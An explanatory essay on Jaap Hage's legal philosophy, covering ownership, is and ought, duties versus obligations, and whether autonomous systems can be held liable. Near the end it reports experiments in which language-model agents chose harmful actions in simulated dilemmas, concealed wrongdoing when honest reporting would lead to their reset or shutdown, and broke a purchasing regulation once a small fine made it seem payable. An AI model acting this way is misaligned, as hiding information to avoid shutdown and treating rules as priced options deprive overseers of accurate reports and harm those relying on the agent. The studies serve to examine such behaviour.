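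Hage's 2013 article for legislators traces the sale of a house under Dutch law. The seller and the buyer sign a document. One rule makes the signing count as entering into a sales contract. Another rule attaches two new facts to the contract: the seller's obligation to transfer ownership and the buyer's obligation to pay. The seller still owns the house at this point.

The parties then go to a notary, who draws up a deed in which the seller declares the transfer and the buyer accepts it. This counts as delivery. For the delivery to count as a valid transfer, the seller needs a title and the competence to transfer the house. The obligation from the contract supplies the title, and a rule attaches the competence to being the owner. If the seller has both, a further rule ends the seller's ownership and makes the buyer the owner. Another rule gives the new owner permission to demolish the house.

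Ownership is an intermediate fact in this chain. Sale, inheritance and other events can lead to it, and various permissions and competences follow from it. Hage takes this picture from the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross.

None of these legal facts can directly change the physical world. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen had tried to link law to that world through sanctions, but an official's duty to impose a sanction is another legal fact, which would need a sanction of its own, and so on. Kelsen stopped the regress by saying that the last official is empowered, but not obliged, to act. Hage prefers "permitted" to "empowered", since seizing someone's goods is a physical act that requires no legal competence. But he points out that the permission has no effect unless the official acts on it, so law can affect the outside world only by motivating people.

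### From "is" to "ought"

In 1964 the American philosopher John Searle used a promise to challenge the old doctrine that one cannot infer what ought to be from what is. In his example, Jones says he promises to pay Smith five dollars. Searle argued that Jones has therefore placed himself under an obligation, so he is under an obligation, and so he ought to pay. Hage objected in 2013 that the argument needs a further premise, that whoever places himself under an obligation is under one. He thought this premise already expresses an ought.

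Hage's own version uses a contract. The first premise is that if the parties to a valid juridical act specify a state of affairs, it will hold in the world of law. The second is that Jones and Smith have made a valid contract specifying that Jones will be obligated to pay Smith five dollars. It follows that Jones has that obligation, and from this that he ought to pay. Hage argues that the first premise contains no ought, since the same rule allows parties to appoint an arbiter or cancel a debt. He also denies that there is a general duty to comply with contracts, because it would only require people to do what they are already obligated to do.

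This improves on Searle's argument less than it seems to. Hage's first premise implies that parties who validly agree to an obligation are under that obligation, which is very close to the premise he criticised in Searle. If Searle's premise expresses an ought, so does Hage's. If it doesn't, Searle's argument didn't have the flaw that Hage found in it.

Hage considers the last step, from Jones having an obligation to what Jones ought to do, the most vulnerable. He concedes that existing systems of deductive logic require an extra premise here, one that would express an ought. He replies that the step still guarantees the truth of its conclusion if "ought" means what Jones ought to do as far as this obligation is concerned, so logicians could adapt their systems to allow it.

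Another objection is that Jones's obligation is merely legal and does not really bind him. Hage answers that one can raise the same doubt about moral obligations, and that anyone who believes in a further kind of bindingness has to explain what it is. This answer treats legal and moral obligations alike, but it will not persuade someone who doubts that either kind really binds.

By 2022 he had changed the claim. He agreed that nobody can deduce an ought from premises that contain none, but thought this no more remarkable than being unable to deduce conclusions about tables from premises about chairs. He argued that it can still be rational to accept an ought conclusion on the basis of such premises. If Alice is rich, a beggar is poor, and a group recognises the rule that the rich must give to the poor, then Alice ought to give the beggar money unless there are reasons against recognising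 this. Since Hage uses "is" to cover all facts, what Alice ought to do is part of what is. He admits that this comes close to postulating his conclusion, but replies that the opposite view is at least as controversial.

### *Foundations and Building Blocks of Law*

*Foundations and Building Blocks of Law* (Hage 2018) treats legal rules and legal facts together. According to its publisher, Boom, the book starts from the relation between language and facts, distinguishes three kinds of facts, and explains how rules constitute one of them. It then analyses the concepts lawyers use to describe legal positions, including duties, obligations, permissions, competences and rights. It also defends several claims that many legal theorists reject, such as the claim that no rules confer powers.

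That claim depends on a distinction between powers and competences. In a lecture, Hage (2015) described a legal power as a side effect of legal rules. For example, people may have the power to lower their local taxes by moving to another town, although no rule was made to give them that power. A competence is a status conferred by a rule, and it is needed for juridical acts such as selling a house or passing a statute.

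Hage also separates duties from obligations, which lawyers often treat as the same. In his 2013 account, a duty belongs to a role or status, such as a house owner's duty to pay property tax, and need not be owed to a particular person. An obligation results from an event, such as a contract or an accident, and is always owed to someone. Both are reasons why a person ought to do something, and what the person ought to do is a kind of summary of these reasons rather than a further reason. Hage admits that the distinctions are partly stipulated, since ordinary speakers use the words interchangeably.

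The concept of a right is less uniform. A creditor's claim is directed at a particular debtor, while ownership gives the owner permissions and competences concerning a thing. In *The (onto)logical structure of law*, Hage (2015) had earlier analysed rights together with duties, obligations, powers and competences. He used the transfer of a piece of land to show legislators how rules connect them.

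Published reviews of the 2018 book seem to be scarce, so it is hard to say how other legal theorists have received it. Hage has continued to build on the book, and his 2022 article refers readers to it for more on contracts and on static and dynamic rules.

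## Whether autonomous systems can be held liable

Hage's 2017 article on the responsibility of autonomous agents, written for the special issue on machine law, extends his interest in social facts to computers. He defines an autonomous agent as a computer program that interacts with the outside world without human interference, with or without a physical body. His examples include stock-trading programs, self-driving cars, weapons and "intelligent" thermostats. He argues that such programs could in principle be liable for damage, because the usual reasons for treating people differently from programs fail.

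In the working paper *Should Autonomous Agents Be Liable for What They Do?*, Hage (2016) claimed that human beings are like autonomous agents, not that autonomous agents are like human beings. Hage (2017) republished the paper as a book chapter.

The argument depends on separating responsibility from liability. H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility", and Hage keeps two of them. An agent is responsible for a result if it caused that result. An agent is liable if it has to bear the consequences, typically by paying damages or being punished. So even if a self-driving car is responsible for a collision, that does not settle whether the car, its owner or its maker should be liable.

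### Attributing agency

The obvious difference between a person and a program is that the person acts intentionally and from free will. Hage grants, for the sake of argument, that programs do neither, but he argues that intention and will, as conscious experiences, have no physical effects. A driver's foot moves because of earlier physical events in the driver's body, not because of the experience of intending to brake. He allows that intentions probably correspond to brain states, and that those brain states do cause movements.

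People still experience themselves as agents and see intentions in what others do. Hage calls this attribution, which means giving something a status that it does not have independently of human minds. A father who deliberately leaves his baby unfed has acted, although his body did nothing. Lawyers also attribute a status to an act when they call it the cause of damage. Responsibility combines agency and causation, so Hage concludes that people attribute it too. They can discover facts that are grounds for attributing responsibility, but they do not discover responsibility itself as they might discover a pond in a forest.

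People have attributed acts to animals, gods and organisations, so they can also attribute them to programs. Hage decides when they should by using the "intentional stance" of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, which treats a system as having beliefs and desires when this best explains or predicts its behaviour. For example, a cruise missile that changes course is easiest to predict if we assume it has a target and knows where the enemy's defences are. To that extent, Hage thinks it is desirable to attribute agency and responsibility to some machines.

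Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, agrees that agency is a matter of attribution and adds evidence from psychology. In one experiment she cites, people were free to choose which finger to move. Magnetic stimulation of the brain then moved a finger, and they reported having decided to move that one. She concludes, more cautiously than Hage, that such findings do not prove that there are no "real" agents, but make the belief in them too uncertain to settle a legal question alone. She also treats intuitions as evidence of what people will accept. Bartosz Brożek and Marek Jakubiec had argued that rules making machines liable would be so far from ordinary experience that they would not be used in practice. Waltermann suspects otherwise, but treats this as an open empirical question.

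The weak point in Hage's argument is the step from "people attribute agency" to "people may attribute it to machines". On his own account of constructivist facts, a group can be mistaken about a social fact, so some attributions are better than others. If intentions correspond to brain states that cause movements, a possibility Hage concedes, then a person who hits somebody on purpose differs physically from one who stumbles, and a legislator may reasonably ask whether a machine has anything comparable. The intentional stance does not answer that question, since one can also predict a thermostat's behaviour by assuming that it wants the room to be warm. Hage does not base liability on the stance alone, and most of the article is about what else could justify liability.

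### Desert and the distracted driver

One reason for holding people liable, but not machines, is that people sometimes deserve it. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful damage, rests on this assumption. Hage replies that understanding a practice from within does not show that it should continue. The practice needs a justification from outside, and he considers what may be the most important one, that people can recognise that an act is wrong and refrain from it for that reason.

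To test this, he asks what it means that someone could have acted differently. He answers in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. Jane could have visited her mother if she does so in at least one possible world. But what is possible depends on what one holds fixed. If one holds only the laws of logic and physics fixed, everybody has the same capacities, and Jane could have driven to her mother's house even if she has never learned to drive. Some facts about Jane must therefore also be held fixed.

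Suppose we take all the facts into account. If determinism is true, only one course of events is compatible with those facts, so the agent could not have acted otherwise. If determinism is false, more than one course is possible, but nothing about the agent determines which one occurs, because everything about the agent is already among the facts. The act is then arbitrary. Hage concludes that the act did not depend on the agent in either case.

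Hage imagines a driver who causes an accident while his children are quarrelling in the back seat. A lawyer who considers the driver's general ability to drive but ignores the quarrel finds that he could have avoided the accident. The finding would have been different if the lawyer had considered everything about that moment, including the quarrel. Choosing which facts to ignore is a normative matter. According to Hage, the lawyer is making a single judgement, that the driver had the capacity to avoid the accident and is responsible for it, so the capacity cannot be the ground for the responsibility. Machines are in the same position, since their behaviour is also either determined or arbitrary.

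Compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if determinism is true, can answer both halves of this dilemma. A determined act can still depend on the agent, because the agent's character and reasoning are among the facts that determine it. If the driver had cared more about the road, he would have kept his eyes on it. Capacities are general and can be tested. A parked car is able to do 150 kilometres an hour, which one can confirm by driving it on another occasion. One can likewise find out whether a driver normally copes with noise from the back seat, and the answer distinguishes him from a driver who has a seizure.

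Hage could reply that somebody still has to decide how well a driver must cope. That is true, but a legislator can set the standard in advance, and a court can establish that the driver meets it before considering whether he is liable. The judgement about the driver's capacity is then separate from the judgement about his liability, and can support it. Hage aimed his dilemma at the capacities approach, but it works better against the more demanding view that people deserve liability only if they could have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances.

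The compatibilist defence doesn't necessarily exclude machines, however. If the ability to respond to reasons is enough for desert, a program with that ability would qualify too. Hakli and Mäkelä argue against this conclusion in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). They grant that engineers might one day give robots every capacity that moral responsibility requires, including consciousness and emotions, but say that such robots would still lack autonomy because of how they acquired those capacities.

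Hakli and Mäkelä use a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works at philosophy twelve hours a day because she values it above everything else. Beth had other values, which she had thought through over many years, until her dean secretly had her brainwashed into sharing Ann's. The two women now think alike, but only Ann is autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä liken robots to Beth. Without an objective from its designers, such as a reward function to maximise, a robot would do nothing. It cannot get rid of this objective, which also guides whatever it learns later.

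This is a good reply to Hage's dilemma, which considers only whether something determined the act, not how. It is less clear that robots are like Beth. The dean overrode values she already had, whereas a new robot has none to override, and children do not choose their genes or upbringing either. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, argues that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility, but Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, deny that robots can be even partly responsible as members of a group of people and machines. Hakli and Mäkelä's subject is moral responsibility, however, and a legislator may have reasons other than desert for imposing liability.

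### Liability for its effects

Hage looks for such reasons in the consequences of liability. He postulates that liability can serve to influence the liable agent's future behaviour, to influence other agents, and to satisfy people who believe that agents should bear the consequences of what they did. He admits that his view of how well it serves these purposes for human beings is speculative.

Holding a machine liable gives little satisfaction, because most people do not think that a machine deserves to be liable. It also has less influence on other people, since they do not identify with machines, although they might infer that if even a machine is liable, they certainly will be. The case for machine liability therefore depends mostly on whether it can affect the machine's own behaviour. A simple program does not take liability into account. Programmers who know that their program will be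 liable may make it more careful, but then liability affects the program only through them. The closest parallel to human liability would be a program that knew it could be liable and considered this when deciding what to do. In 2017 Hage knew of no working system that could do this, though he thought it quite likely that one could already be built.

Hage concludes that there is no fundamental reason why autonomous systems should not be liable, but that making their programmers or users liable may work better. He treats this as an empirical question whose answer may vary between systems and over time. The 2016 paper was slightly bolder; its answer was "guardedly affirmative", and its position was that making autonomous agents liable is sometimes desirable.

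Hage's three purposes do not include compensating victims, a central function of tort law. Earlier in the article he mentions distributive justice as something liability might achieve, but he leaves it out of his list. The omission matters because a program normally owns nothing, so a person it injures could not collect damages from it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests a remedy modelled on the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave managed and that capped the owner's liability. AI agents would need registered capital or insurance. This would compensate victims, but compulsory insurance for owners would also do so without making the machine liable.

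Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised a broader worry in the same volume of the journal. The European Parliament had just asked the European Commission to consider making advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Bryson and her co-authors accept that the law can make a machine a legal person but, like Hage, they look at the consequences, and they object that people could use such a person to shield themselves from liability. Their example is the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to corner the tin market. When the price collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts, and its creditors could not recover the money from the states because their contracts were with the Council. Courts rarely hold a company's owners liable for its debts, and an autonomous machine may have nobody directing it.

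Their objection does not affect Hage's claim about what is possible, but it makes the practical case for machine liability much harder to make. Waltermann answers that several parties can be liable at once. The Principles of European Tort Law, a set of non-binding model rules, allow a victim in some cases to claim full compensation from any one of the liable parties. Under such a rule, an owner could not avoid paying by pointing to the machine's liability. But if the machine has no money, the owner pays everything, and the machine's liability is useful only if it changes what machines do. Waltermann leaves open whether machines should be liable at all.

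### Whether AI agents respond to penalties

AI agents can now respond to information about their own accountability. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, put language models in simulated dilemmas. In one, an agent discovers a data theft, but reporting it would endanger a contract worth $1.2 billion. When the instructions pushed agents towards breaking rules and did not mention liability, 70.3% of runs ended with the agent choosing a harmful action. The rate fell to 57.6% when agents were told that they bore full responsibility and could face audits, reduced privileges or termination, and rose to 76.9% when they were told that the user was responsible.

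The effect is real but modest, since most runs still ended badly. Sanctions may also give an agent a reason to conceal information. In half of the scenarios, honest reporting would have led to a measure such as a reset or shutdown, and the models chose the harmful action in about 73% of those runs in the main experiment.

Fines can increase or reduce compliance. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. Its compliance fell to 34% when the prompt added an unlikely fine of $2,400, and returned to 100% with a likely fine of $7,200. The small fine seems to have made the model treat a violation as something it could pay for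 rather than something forbidden. Five of the models always complied with the command, with or without the small fine.

Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance also rose from 8% to 92% when the prompt reported that another company had been fined, in a test with a weaker wording of the rule and a small fine. Liability may therefore influence other machines more than Hage expected. But the fines in this experiment fell on the company, so the results support making companies liable at least as much as making their agents liable.

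Other experiments have had differing results. In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated crime rates fell as the described punishments became more severe, but the models were playing the part of people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports on a game in which four players decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. The option of punishing one another raises final-round contributions by about twelve tokens when people play, but lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens among the AI agents.

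None of these experiments tested legal liability, and no published study seems to have. The agents had no money of their own to lose, and nobody could sue them. The capacity that Hage found missing in 2017 now exists, at least in a simple form, but nobody yet knows whether making an agent liable would achieve more than making its owner liable.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) gives one reason to think that autonomous systems might be held liable. Making people liable for a harm deters nothing if they could not practicably have prevented it. This is too strong in general, because an owner who expects to pay for unpreventable harm may decide not to use the system at all.

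### Present law

Existing tort law treats AI systems as objects, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), and only persons such as owners, manufacturers or users can be liable. Idaho and Utah have passed statutes against legal personhood for AI.

In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect. Importers and some other businesses can also be liable. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 product liability directive, which also makes producers liable, covers earlier ones. Neither directive makes the AI system itself liable. National law largely determines when a careless user is liable.
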